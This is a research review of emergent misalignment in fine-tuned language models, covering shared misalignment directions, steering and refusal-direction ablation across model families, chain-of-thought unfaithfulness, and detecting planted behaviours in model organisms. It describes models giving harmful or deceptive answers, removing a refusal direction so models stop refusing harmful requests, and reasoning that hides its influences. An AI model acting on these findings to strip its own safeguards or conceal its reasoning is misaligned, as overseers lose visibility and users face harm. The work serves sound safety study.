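Some schedules seemed to lead to a much safer solution when tested on 24 questions, but the difference almost disappeared with several hundred. Sampling more answers per question was no substitute for adding questions, because the 24-question results already used 50 or 100 answers per question. These figures are the largest gap among many pairs, so they overstate the noise in a typical comparison, but researchers who search their runs for an exception also select extreme gaps.

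In this experiment, the training loss predicted misalignment better than the schedule did. On the 320 harmfulness questions, the correlation between loss and alignment scores was 0.84, so runs that fitted the risky advice more closely tended to be more misaligned. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that misalignment comes after the model has learned its task, because they measured learning by how insecure the code was, and the loss can keep falling after that measure has levelled off.

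Zhang's team tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset, so other combinations might behave differently. Still, their result suggests that one model may be less misaligned than another just because it learned less from the harmful data. Comparing seeds or families at similar training progress would help to rule that out.

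## Whether one internal direction explains emergent misalignment

A model trained on bad medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice both give harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that the original model already has an internal direction for misalignment, and both datasets push the model along it. Soligo and colleagues proposed such a common direction in 2025. According to Li and colleagues' account of that work, the directions in models misaligned by different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), a later paper from Soligo's group, again reports that different fine-tuned models converge on one linear representation of misalignment. If this holds generally, developers could deal with emergent misalignment by monitoring or removing a single direction, whatever data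 caused it.

### Computing and comparing directions

The usual method is a difference of means. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, used 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. At a given layer, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens of each answer. The direction is

v = (1/50) · Σᵢ [h̄ᵢ(misaligned) − h̄ᵢ(aligned)],

where h̄ᵢ is the average activation for an answer to prompt i. They then scaled v to length 1.

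Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. The activations of Qwen2.5-14B have 5,120 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.014. Chance would not produce a similarity of 0.8.

Cosine similarity is a weak test of whether two datasets give the same direction, because activations vary much more along some axes than others. Suppose they typically vary by 10 units along one axis and by 1 along another, and two datasets give the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their similarity is 0.98. Whitening, which divides each axis by its usual variation, turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a similarity of 0. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that whitening reduced the similarity between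 Qwen2.5-32B's directions for risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. But whitening can also skew the comparison, because it gives more weight to axes along which the activations hardly vary.

Computing directions from the same texts can also make them agree. Haseeb and Tahir computed directions for their medical, financial and sports models on the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model. The three models share a base and are given the same text, so their directions would probably agree to some extent even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Computing the base model's direction on the same pairs would show how much. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the direction may encode content or style, and use it only to trace which components matter.

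### A subspace extracted before fine-tuning

The best evidence for a shared structure comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, in which Nadaf looked for that structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. A persona here is a type of character the model can imitate. Nadaf gave the model each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The answer stayed the same, so any difference in the model's activations on the answer came from the description.

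Nadaf collected these differences in four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four main directions in each, which span a four-dimensional "persona subspace". The average overlap between two domains' persona subspaces was 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones would score 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so high overlap between domains is not unique to misalignment. But the part shared by the persona subspaces was mostly distinct from the part shared by the style subspaces, with an overlap of 0.18.

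In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model while removing the persona subspace from its activations:

h′ = h − Ph,

where Ph is the part of the activation h that lies in the subspace.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Remove the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace of the same rank throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Add the persona subspace to the original model, at increasing strengths | 0.0% to 45.4% |

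The 27.7% comes from three fine-tuning seeds, with a 95% interval of 21% to 35%. Adding a random vector of the same size to the original model caused no misalignment, so the effect depends on the particular subspace. This is much stronger evidence than a high cosine similarity alone.

However, the intervention also seems to have stopped the model from learning its narrow task, since Nadaf's measure of narrow learning fell from 0.90 to zero. This measure uses the same alignment scores as the main result, so anything that made all the answers look aligned would lower it. Still, misalignment may have disappeared because the model could not learn to give bad advice and so had nothing to generalise. The random control is also imperfect, because a random subspace may contain a much smaller share of the model's activity than the persona subspace does, and Nadaf did not run a control matched on that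 share.

Removing the subspace after fine-tuning had a smaller effect, reducing misalignment by 36%. Other mechanisms may cause the remaining misalignment, or removal may be less effective at that stage. Nadaf also tried to stop the weights from changing along the subspace by removing it from the gradient instead of the activations. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in that test's control.

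Nadaf then compared three published models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Their activations had moved in nearly the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.90. Matched random adapters scored 0.11, a more realistic baseline than 0.014. But the three datasets all consist of advice, were released by one research group and were tested on one base model. The comparison included no model trained on insecure code.

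### Features and heads that recur

An informal check gives some evidence on whether the same features change across seeds. A researcher fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on bad medical advice, which misaligned both, and listed the 200 SAE features that changed most in each. The researcher then repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds per model. In Llama, 145 features appeared in the top 200 for all three seeds, and in Qwen 158 did. All ten features that the researcher had linked to misalignment recurred in all three Llama runs, but only five of the ten did in Qwen, a lower share than for the list as a whole. The researcher didn't retrain the SAE, so the check doesn't measure the variation that retraining would add.

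In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested more models but only one seed. They fine-tuned a Llama, a Qwen and two Gemma models on harmful medical, legal and security advice, and compared each with a copy trained on good advice. In all four, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. Three of the four Llama features that caused misalignment when steered matched ones that Arditi and Chen reported in 2025. Both studies used the same Llama SAE, which made a match possible but did not guarantee it.

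Steering with one feature made as many as 62% of a Gemma 3 model's answers misaligned. But several features could cause misalignment in the same model, and they led to different kinds of harm. In Gemma 2, one produced declarations about ruling the world, another produced rigid rules about gender, and a third produced calls for mass mobilisation. How much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it caused under steering. A direction that can cause misalignment is therefore not necessarily the one through which fine-tuning causes it.

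Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared attention heads in their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They copied each head's output from a misaligned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model along the misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, three were in the top five for all three advice datasets. Random top fives would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. Replacing each model's top five heads with their base versions lowered misalignment from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 42% to 11% in the sports model. Replacing random heads from the same layers had little effect.

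The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Transferring their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another restored an average of 59% to 119% of their effect on the preference for misaligned answers. Both tests used only nine prompts. Like Nadaf's comparison, they show agreement between advice datasets on one base model.

### Directions that do not match

Li and colleagues found that in Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, but the direction for insecure code was unrelated to the medical one. They also rewrote the medical content as code. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from the rewritten data had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the original data. Across all their models and datasets, using the code format instead of the advice format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

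*Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, an informal draft by Hunter, compared six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two medical models from different research groups had directions similar to each other, as did a financial and a sports model, but the similarities between the two pairs were weak or negative. Models trained on profanity or malicious answers formed a third group. The draft is inconsistent about its overall conclusion, since its introduction describes a dominant shared component but its results are evidence against one.

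| Study and base model | Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unusual aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| | Medical advice and the same content as code | 0.46 |
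| | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |
| Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code with different fine-tuning seeds | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| | Insecure code and medical advice | 0.27, whitened |
| | Medical and financial advice | 0.12, whitened |
| | Financial and sports advice | 0.04, whitened |
| *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, Llama-3.1-8B | Medical advice, two research groups | 0.85 |
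| | Financial and sports advice | 0.75 |

Drake and Eberstadt's seed comparison shows how much agreement to expect from the same dataset. Reruns on insecure code gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, while the code direction from each of four LoRA seeds had a similarity of 0.18 to 0.30 with the medical direction. The difference between datasets is therefore much larger than the variation between seeds. Estimation error is also unlikely to explain the difference between datasets, since two halves of the same data gave almost identical directions.

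The studies disagree about which datasets have similar directions and how similar they are. Li's team found no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code, but this pair was the most similar of the six that Drake and Eberstadt compared. Medical and financial advice had similar directions in Olmo, but not in Hunter's Llama models or in Drake and Eberstadt's whitened comparison. These studies differ in base model, training and whether they whitened the directions, so comparing them cannot show which difference causes the disagreement.

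Ablation supports the view that directions depend on the dataset. Removing the medical Olmo model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3%. An unrelated direction should have had little effect, so the rise suggests that the insecure-code direction also helped keep the medical model's answers safe. The rise could also be a side effect of ablation at that layer, and Li's team do not report results for ablating a random direction.

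Drake and Eberstadt did use a random control. Removing their medical model's own direction lowered misalignment from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. Removing the code direction did not reduce misalignment either.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The training method can affect emergent misalignment as much as the data does. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA and, separately, with full fine-tuning. After LoRA, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The difference held across four seeds. Full fine-tuning still produced little misalignment when they changed the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

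They also measured whether training moved the model's activations towards or away from the misalignment direction.

| Training on insecure code | Similarity between the change and the misalignment direction |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 |

Over four seeds, full fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average shift of −0.073 along the direction. Full fine-tuning on secure code averaged −0.065, so the movement away from the direction comes from full fine-tuning itself rather than the harmful data. Only the positive shift under LoRA was specific to insecure code.

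Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses a misaligned persona the model already has. Full fine-tuning can learn the skill directly. This would explain why misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. But in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, LoRA caused little misalignment at any rank, so limited capacity alone is not enough to produce it.

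Full fine-tuning can also cause misalignment. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Drake and Eberstadt, found that even insecure code caused misalignment in GPT-4o under full fine-tuning. Results about the misalignment direction under LoRA should therefore be tested separately under full fine-tuning.

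Steering a model away from the direction during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from misalignment. Across three seeds, the misalignment rate rose from an average of 24.2% without steering to 49.7% with it. When they steered with random directions instead, the rate stayed at or below the unsteered level. They attribute the increase to the model compensating for the steering by learning to move more strongly towards misalignment.

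This is compatible with Nadaf's result, because removing a component differs from repeatedly pushing against it. Drake and Eberstadt also tried removal, with LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model largely kept its tendency to write insecure code, so the reduction here probably did not come from a failure to learn the task. But the effect was partial, and they used only one seed.

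### Sudden turns during training

Turner and colleagues reported another internal sign of emergent misalignment in 2025, a sudden turn in the weights of a small LoRA adapter as harmful behaviour appeared. Rao and colleagues looked for it while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They measured the turn at step t as the cosine similarity between

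w(t − 5) − w(t) and w(t + 5) − w(t),

where w is a vector of adapter weights. A value of −1 means that training continued in a straight line, and +1 means that it reversed.

The weight data showed a peak near step 200 of the first risky phase, but this peak did not match the change in behaviour. Later phases had many peaks, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The comparison with behaviour may be inexact, because the weight data are labelled as coming from a rank-1 adapter and the behavioural scores from larger adapters. Even so, the irregular pattern in later phases is a good reason to check the model's answers before treating such a peak as a sign of misalignment.

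Answer length largely explained the rapid realignment in Rao's first runs, and it could also affect the direction itself. If safe answers are long and risky ones are short, the difference between their mean activations would partly reflect length. That direction could recur in every seed without explaining misalignment.

### Predicting which prompts change

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment spreads from the training data to prompts that the base model represents in a similar way. For 822 prompts, they measured how far each prompt's activations in the base model were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged the prompts in groups and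 reported the best layer for each model. But the correlation was close to zero before fine-tuning, so it does reflect an effect of the training.

They take this as evidence against a general evil persona, which should affect all prompts alike. When they instructed four original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, but it varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. Fine-tuning Olmo on insecure code gave almost the same correlation (−0.65) as instructing it to be evil, so the comparison does not rule out an evil persona in that model.

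Zhang and colleagues also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict which questions will get misaligned answers. A related experiment shows how harmful behaviour can spread without general misalignment. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models on appropriate advice about selecting farm animals by sex. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51% on questions about gender equality among people, but stayed below 2% on the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. The base models represented the animal and human questions similarly, and training shifted both representations in similar ways.

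### A shared subspace or separate directions

The evidence does not support a single direction for all emergent misalignment. Different datasets could still correspond to different directions within one shared subspace. Li's similarity of −0.04 rules out a common direction for medical advice and insecure code in Olmo, but not a common subspace, because two perpendicular directions can lie in the same plane.

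In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. Models trained on medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers. Data format cannot fully explain this split, since the legal and security advice models answered the same way as the code model. In a preliminary test, classifiers that detected harmful behaviour from one model's activations worked well on the others. The models may therefore represent harmfulness similarly but describe themselves differently.

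The kind of misaligned behaviour also varies. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with similar overall misalignment rates often differed in which behaviours had changed. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each combination of model and dataset was trained with only one seed. But a direction that predicts the overall rate might not predict what kind of harm a model will do.

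A shared subspace is plausible for advice datasets on the same Qwen model, where Nadaf's intervention results and Haseeb and Tahir's findings on attention heads both support it. Separate or only partly shared directions fit the evidence better for insecure code and for other model families. Most of the conflicting results come from different base models and training methods, so it is uncertain exactly when the subspace is shared.

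An experiment to separate the two readings would use medical advice and insecure code, with each presented both as advice and as code. Researchers would fine-tune at least two model families on all four datasets, with several seeds each. Before fine-tuning, they would extract one subspace from each base model, which they would then remove during training. As a control, they would remove a random subspace that carries the same share of the model's activity.

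Removing the structure should prevent misalignment from all four datasets if it is shared, but only from some if the directions are specific to each dataset. The researchers would also need to check that the models still learned their narrow tasks, using a measure that does not depend on alignment scores, such as whether the code contains security flaws. They would need base models that reliably become misaligned when trained on insecure code. Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model would be unsuitable because training on insecure code made 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers misaligned, while training on the same code presented as teaching material made 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned.

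## Steering and refusal directions in different model families

Activations in different model families are not directly comparable, so researchers can't simply take a direction from a Qwen model and add it to a Llama model's activations. To test a steering result in another family, they repeat the procedure that produced the direction and check whether the new direction has the same effect. In Trott's terms, this is a test of functional correspondence.

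### Three steering methods in up to 36 models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated three published steering methods on models from 14 families, with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters. The first, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It scores each candidate token x by

log [q(final)(x) / q(early)(x)],

where q(final) is the model's own probability for the token and q(early) is the probability it would give if it stopped at an earlier layer. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 at both layers, while the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The model would normally give the wrong answer, but DoLa picks the right one because its ratio is 3 instead of 1.

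The original DoLa paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva et al. tested ten models from seven families on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia. None of the other eight models improved noticeably, and the largest Qwen model's accuracy fell from 44% to 39%. On a second test of factual accuracy, the original Llama gained five points and no other model gained more than one.

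Some of the published gain in Llama also came from a scoring error. The original study added up DoLa's scores without converting them to probabilities, which favoured longer answers. Correcting this lowered Llama's score with DoLa on one TruthfulQA measure from 0.64 to 0.52. Da Silva's team got 0.62 without DoLa, just by adding a constant to every token's score.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. Given five pairs such as "hot, cold", a model will usually continue with antonyms. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and researchers add it to the activations on a prompt without examples. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer on a prompt with examples, and researchers substitute it for the activation on the new prompt. The original studies tested a handful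 of models, including GPT-J and Llama 2. Da Silva's team tested function vectors on 36 models and task vectors on 29, with tasks such as antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation.

| Method | Recovers 50% of five-example accuracy | Recovers 90% | Recovers 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

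These are shares of model–task pairs, so a single model could succeed on capitals and fail on translation. The tuned figures are optimistic because the researchers appear to have chosen the best settings by their score on the same 50 test words. For a 32-layer model, they searched about 2,000 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads. Even with this tuning, function vectors failed to recover half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the pairs.

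The models also differed in how many heads a function vector needed. For the capital-city task, two of GPT-J's 448 heads were nearly enough. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector had no effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The idea that a few heads carry the information about a task came from work on models like GPT-J and doesn't describe Mistral well.

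On average, function vectors worked better in post-trained models than in their base versions, while task vectors worked worse. Whether fine-tuning seems to make a model easier to steer therefore depends on the steering method.

### The refusal direction in five families

Refusal is a good test case because developers train it into almost every chat model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Thirteen models is a large sample for interpretability, and for a time this was among the best-replicated findings about what fine-tuning produces.

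Gupta, Saha and colleagues reported less uniform results in *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026). For each of five models, they computed a direction from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then measured how often the model refused with the direction removed and with it added. The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much removing the direction changed the model's predictions on ordinary requests. Arditi's team had accepted only directions that scored below 0.1.

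| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after removal | Harmless requests refused, before and after addition | Disturbance on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R 7B | 68% → 33% | 0% → 41% (half of all outputs garbled) | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% → 59% | 1% → 24% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% → 94% | 0% → 33% | 1.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% → 100% | 0% → 1% | 11.34 |

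Removing the refusal direction lowered refusal in three models and raised it in the other two. Removing a random direction changed refusal by no more than two points in any model, so a small disturbance alone doesn't explain these effects. But only Command-R's direction passed the disturbance check. In Gemma, removing the original direction garbled the text, and the 100% figure comes from a corrected version.

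Both adding the direction and removing it made Qwen refuse more often. This also doesn't fit a simple reversal. If the direction promoted compliance in Qwen, adding it should have made refusals rarer or left them at zero. Most likely, removing the direction damaged something else, and Qwen tends to refuse when it is damaged.

The small drop in Llama's refusal rate is also weak evidence for a refusal direction. As a control, Gupta and colleagues removed the direction of the model's average activation, which has no special connection with refusal, and this lowered the rate by more.

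The direction was more reliable for predicting unsafe behavior than for controlling it. Gupta's study mainly examined agents, which often made unsafe tool calls in response to requests they had refused in chat. In all five models, weaker activation along the direction predicted an unsafe call. When one unsafe and one safe case were picked at random, the unsafe one had the weaker activation 76% to 86% of the time. Restoring the activation to its level in chat prevented 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models then made no call at all. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly controls whether a model acts, and has much less effect on how safely it acts.

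### Why raw strengths are not comparable

The amount of the direction that Gupta's team added ranged from 7 in Mistral to about 18,500 in Gemma. Activation vectors are much longer in some models than in others, and their length also varies between layers, so these amounts don't show how much harder one model is to steer than another. Adding 10 units changes an activation of length 20 by 50% of its length, but changes one of length 20,000 by only 0.05%.

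One remedy is to set the strength as a fraction of the activation's own length:

h′ = h + c · ‖h‖ · v,

where h is the activation, ‖h‖ is its length, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and c is the fraction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses this rule to compare three models, with c between 0 and 1. Gupta's team used a different yardstick, the gap between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured along the direction. Both the 7 and the 18,500 are one such gap.

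In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered 17 models from five families towards concepts such as Paris. With the same raw coefficient throughout, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer, which looked like an ability that emerges with scale. But that coefficient moved the activation by 12% to 27% of its length, with no clear relation to model size.

When Wu and colleagues used the scaled rule but fixed the layer and strength in advance, steering now seemed to get worse with size. The share of concepts that passed their tests in the five Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%. When they chose the layer and strength separately for each model, using some of the concepts and testing on the rest, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, with no significant trend. Steering also worked in all five of the larger models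 they tested, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

Some differences between models remain after scaling. In Gupta's experiment, adding one gap's worth of the direction made Qwen refuse a third of harmless requests but had almost no effect on Gemma. At 1.5 times that amount, 91% of Gemma's outputs were garbled. If any strength of this direction makes Gemma refuse without garbling its outputs, the range of such strengths must be narrow.

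### Different refusal vectors, similar circuits

Quite different directions can have the same effect within a single model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B by averaging activations and by two kinds of training. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers then traced which connections in later layers carried each vector's effect on the output.

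The resulting circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. They were also interchangeable: the circuit found with one vector carried most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice the size carried less than 10% of it. The overlap figure is somewhat generous, both because it counts shared connections as a fraction of the smaller circuit and because all three vectors were applied at the same layer. But the interchange test doesn't depend on how overlap is counted. Much of the debate about a common misalignment direction relies on cosine similarity, which would not have shown this agreement.

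*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Steering with any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

Some features of the circuits also recurred across families. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, 8% to 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Cheng and colleagues also froze the attention scores, which determine how much weight each head gives to each token, and steering lost only about 9% of its performance on average across the three families. Refusal steering therefore seems to act mainly on the information that heads pass along. A functional description like this can carry over between families, although this one comes from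 one model in each.

### How specific a function vector is

A steering vector can work without being special. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared function vectors with other directions of the same length in one Llama and one Qwen model. They gave the models prompts in which the example answers had been shuffled, so that "dog" might go with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The vector's job was to restore the task that the shuffling had hidden. They measured its effect as

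E = (average gain from the vector) / (average gain from a reference intervention),

where the gain is the rise in the model's preference for the correct answer. The reference intervention copied in the activations from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish was specific to its task. It scored 0.824, while four comparison directions scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the vector for turning present tense into past scored 0.544, above a random direction (0.175) but below three structured comparison directions (0.612 to 0.665), one of which was a function vector for a different task.

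This is not yet evidence that the Llama and Qwen families differ. Shih and colleagues tested each model on a different task, chosen because steering worked well on it. Llama's vector was also 26 times as long as the typical difference between its activations on shuffled and unshuffled prompts, while Qwen's was 77 times as long as the same difference in Qwen. Qwen may have responded to several directions partly because, by this measure, the intervention pushed it about three times as far from its usual activations.

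Shortening the vectors to the natural size of the difference almost eliminated the effect in both models (0.017 in Llama and 0.007 in Qwen). Copying in the correct activation at only the chosen layer also had little effect. A function vector can evidently produce the right answer without recreating the activation the model has when it does the task unaided.

### Steering for faithful reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, but they sometimes leave out what influenced them. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (2026) reported that steering could recover up to 46% of such cases, with side effects below 5%. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how far this kind of steering generalises. They added cues that pointed to a wrong answer, such as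 a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, and measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned the cue.

Steering worked reliably in only one of three models, Gemma 3 12B. On general-knowledge questions, it raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue from 62% to 89%. Among answers that followed the cue, the share that didn't mention it fell from 31% to 5%. On two harder sets of questions, the gains were 7 to 10 points. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, the average change was close to zero.

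Steering changed many responses in both directions, which the net change doesn't show. For one cue, steering made Gemma 3 12B start mentioning the cue in 15% of cases and stop mentioning it in another 15%. The earlier study counted recoveries only among the unfaithful cases and reported losses separately, so its 46% can't be compared directly with these figures.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish whether steering works at all in a given setting from whether a vector made in one setting works in another. They had much better results with transfer between settings. Vectors made from one cue or dataset worked about as well on another as the vectors made for it, and four ways of constructing the vector gave nearly equal results. In Qwen, vectors from two datasets had no effect on those datasets but affected a third, so researchers who tested them only on their source datasets might have concluded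 that Qwen had no such direction.

It is unclear why the two other models responded so little. All three were steered at the same strengths (2.5, 5 and 7.5), which were not adjusted for the size of each model's activations, and Qwen showed a marginal overall effect only at 7.5. The researchers chose the layers using probes that fitted their training data perfectly but did much worse on new data, a weakness they acknowledge. The smaller Gemma and Qwen models may lack a usable direction for mentioning cues, or they may have needed a different layer or stronger steering.

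### No direction, another role or poor tuning

Steering can fail in a new model family for at least three reasons. The model may have no direction for the behaviour, the direction may have a different function there, or the researchers may have used the wrong layer or strength. Most published failures don't show which reason applies.

Poor tuning is the easiest explanation to check, by searching over layers and strengths on separate data. It explains many of the failures of function vectors, because with tuning they recovered 90% of five-example accuracy in 52% of model–task pairs, up from 20%. No search can cover every setting, so failing to find one that works is only weak evidence that no direction exists.

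Other measurements can help predict whether steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a vector works better when the examples used to make it point in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average may not represent anything in the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that how well a concept could be read linearly from the activations predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. By that measure, 5 of 23 concepts were steerable in the smallest Pythia model tested and 9 of 23 in the largest, so some smaller models may really lack a usable direction. But in Nguyen's experiments on the hardest questions, how well a probe could detect that a model would mention a cue was unrelated to how well steering worked.

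The results for DoLa come closest to showing that some models lack what a method relies on, although DoLa relies on a pattern across layers instead of a direction. It assumes that the right answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong one over successive layers. In many of the models that Da Silva's team examined, the probabilities of both answers stayed near zero and then rose at the same layer, which leaves little for DoLa to exploit. Changing its settings barely helped.

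To show that a direction has another role, researchers need to know what else it changes and whether other directions of the same size have the same effects, since a change of sign after removal is not enough by itself. Shih's comparison directions provide this kind of test, as does Gupta's finding that restoring the refusal signal mostly stopped models from calling tools.

The five-family test of refusal directions is less conclusive than its table suggests. In Qwen and Llama, Gupta's team found directions that passed the disturbance check at some layers, but the automatic selection rule picked other layers, so poor tuning could explain the results. In Mistral and Gemma, no layer in the range they searched had a direction that passed. A clean direction might lie outside that range, or these models might not have one. Cheng's team did steer refusal in smaller Gemma and Qwen models, so it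 is too early to conclude that either family represents refusal in a fundamentally different way.

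## Detecting planted behaviours in models trained in different ways

To show that a tool can find hidden behaviour, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. Nobody has a complete list of what ordinary training puts into a model, so researchers test tools on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a particular behaviour. They give one of these models to an investigator (often another language model) who does not know which behaviour they planted, and check whether the tool helps the investigator find it. A tool that works on one model organism may not work on a model that acquired the same behaviour through different training.

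### Early successes

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reported some of the strongest results. The team tested 32 organisms in addition to the financial-advice model. They turned the averaged activation differences into words with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt and records the tokens the model then predicts. Between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were related to the fine-tuning data, depending on the organism and model.

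The team gave these tokens and some steered answers to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. When the agent could ask the models five questions, it identified the broad subject for 91% of the organisms. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Broad chat training left few or no traces. For models trained on false facts, adding just one web text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could at best name the general topic, on average. But mixing in web text also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in a small Llama model.

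*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success with a different tool, a modified crosscoder. Ordinary crosscoders produce spurious model-specific features and tend to miss small, narrow changes. The modified version gives extra weight to differences between the two models. It found features that controlled the planted behaviour in ten organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters, built on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. However, these were the same four kinds of organism that Minder's team had used, so the agreement provides little evidence about other kinds of training.

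Stage-wise model diffing, a method from Anthropic, has also worked on a new model and with a new tool. It starts with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary text. Researchers then fine-tune the SAE along two routes, introducing either the fine-tuned model or the new data first, and look for features whose directions change most on both.

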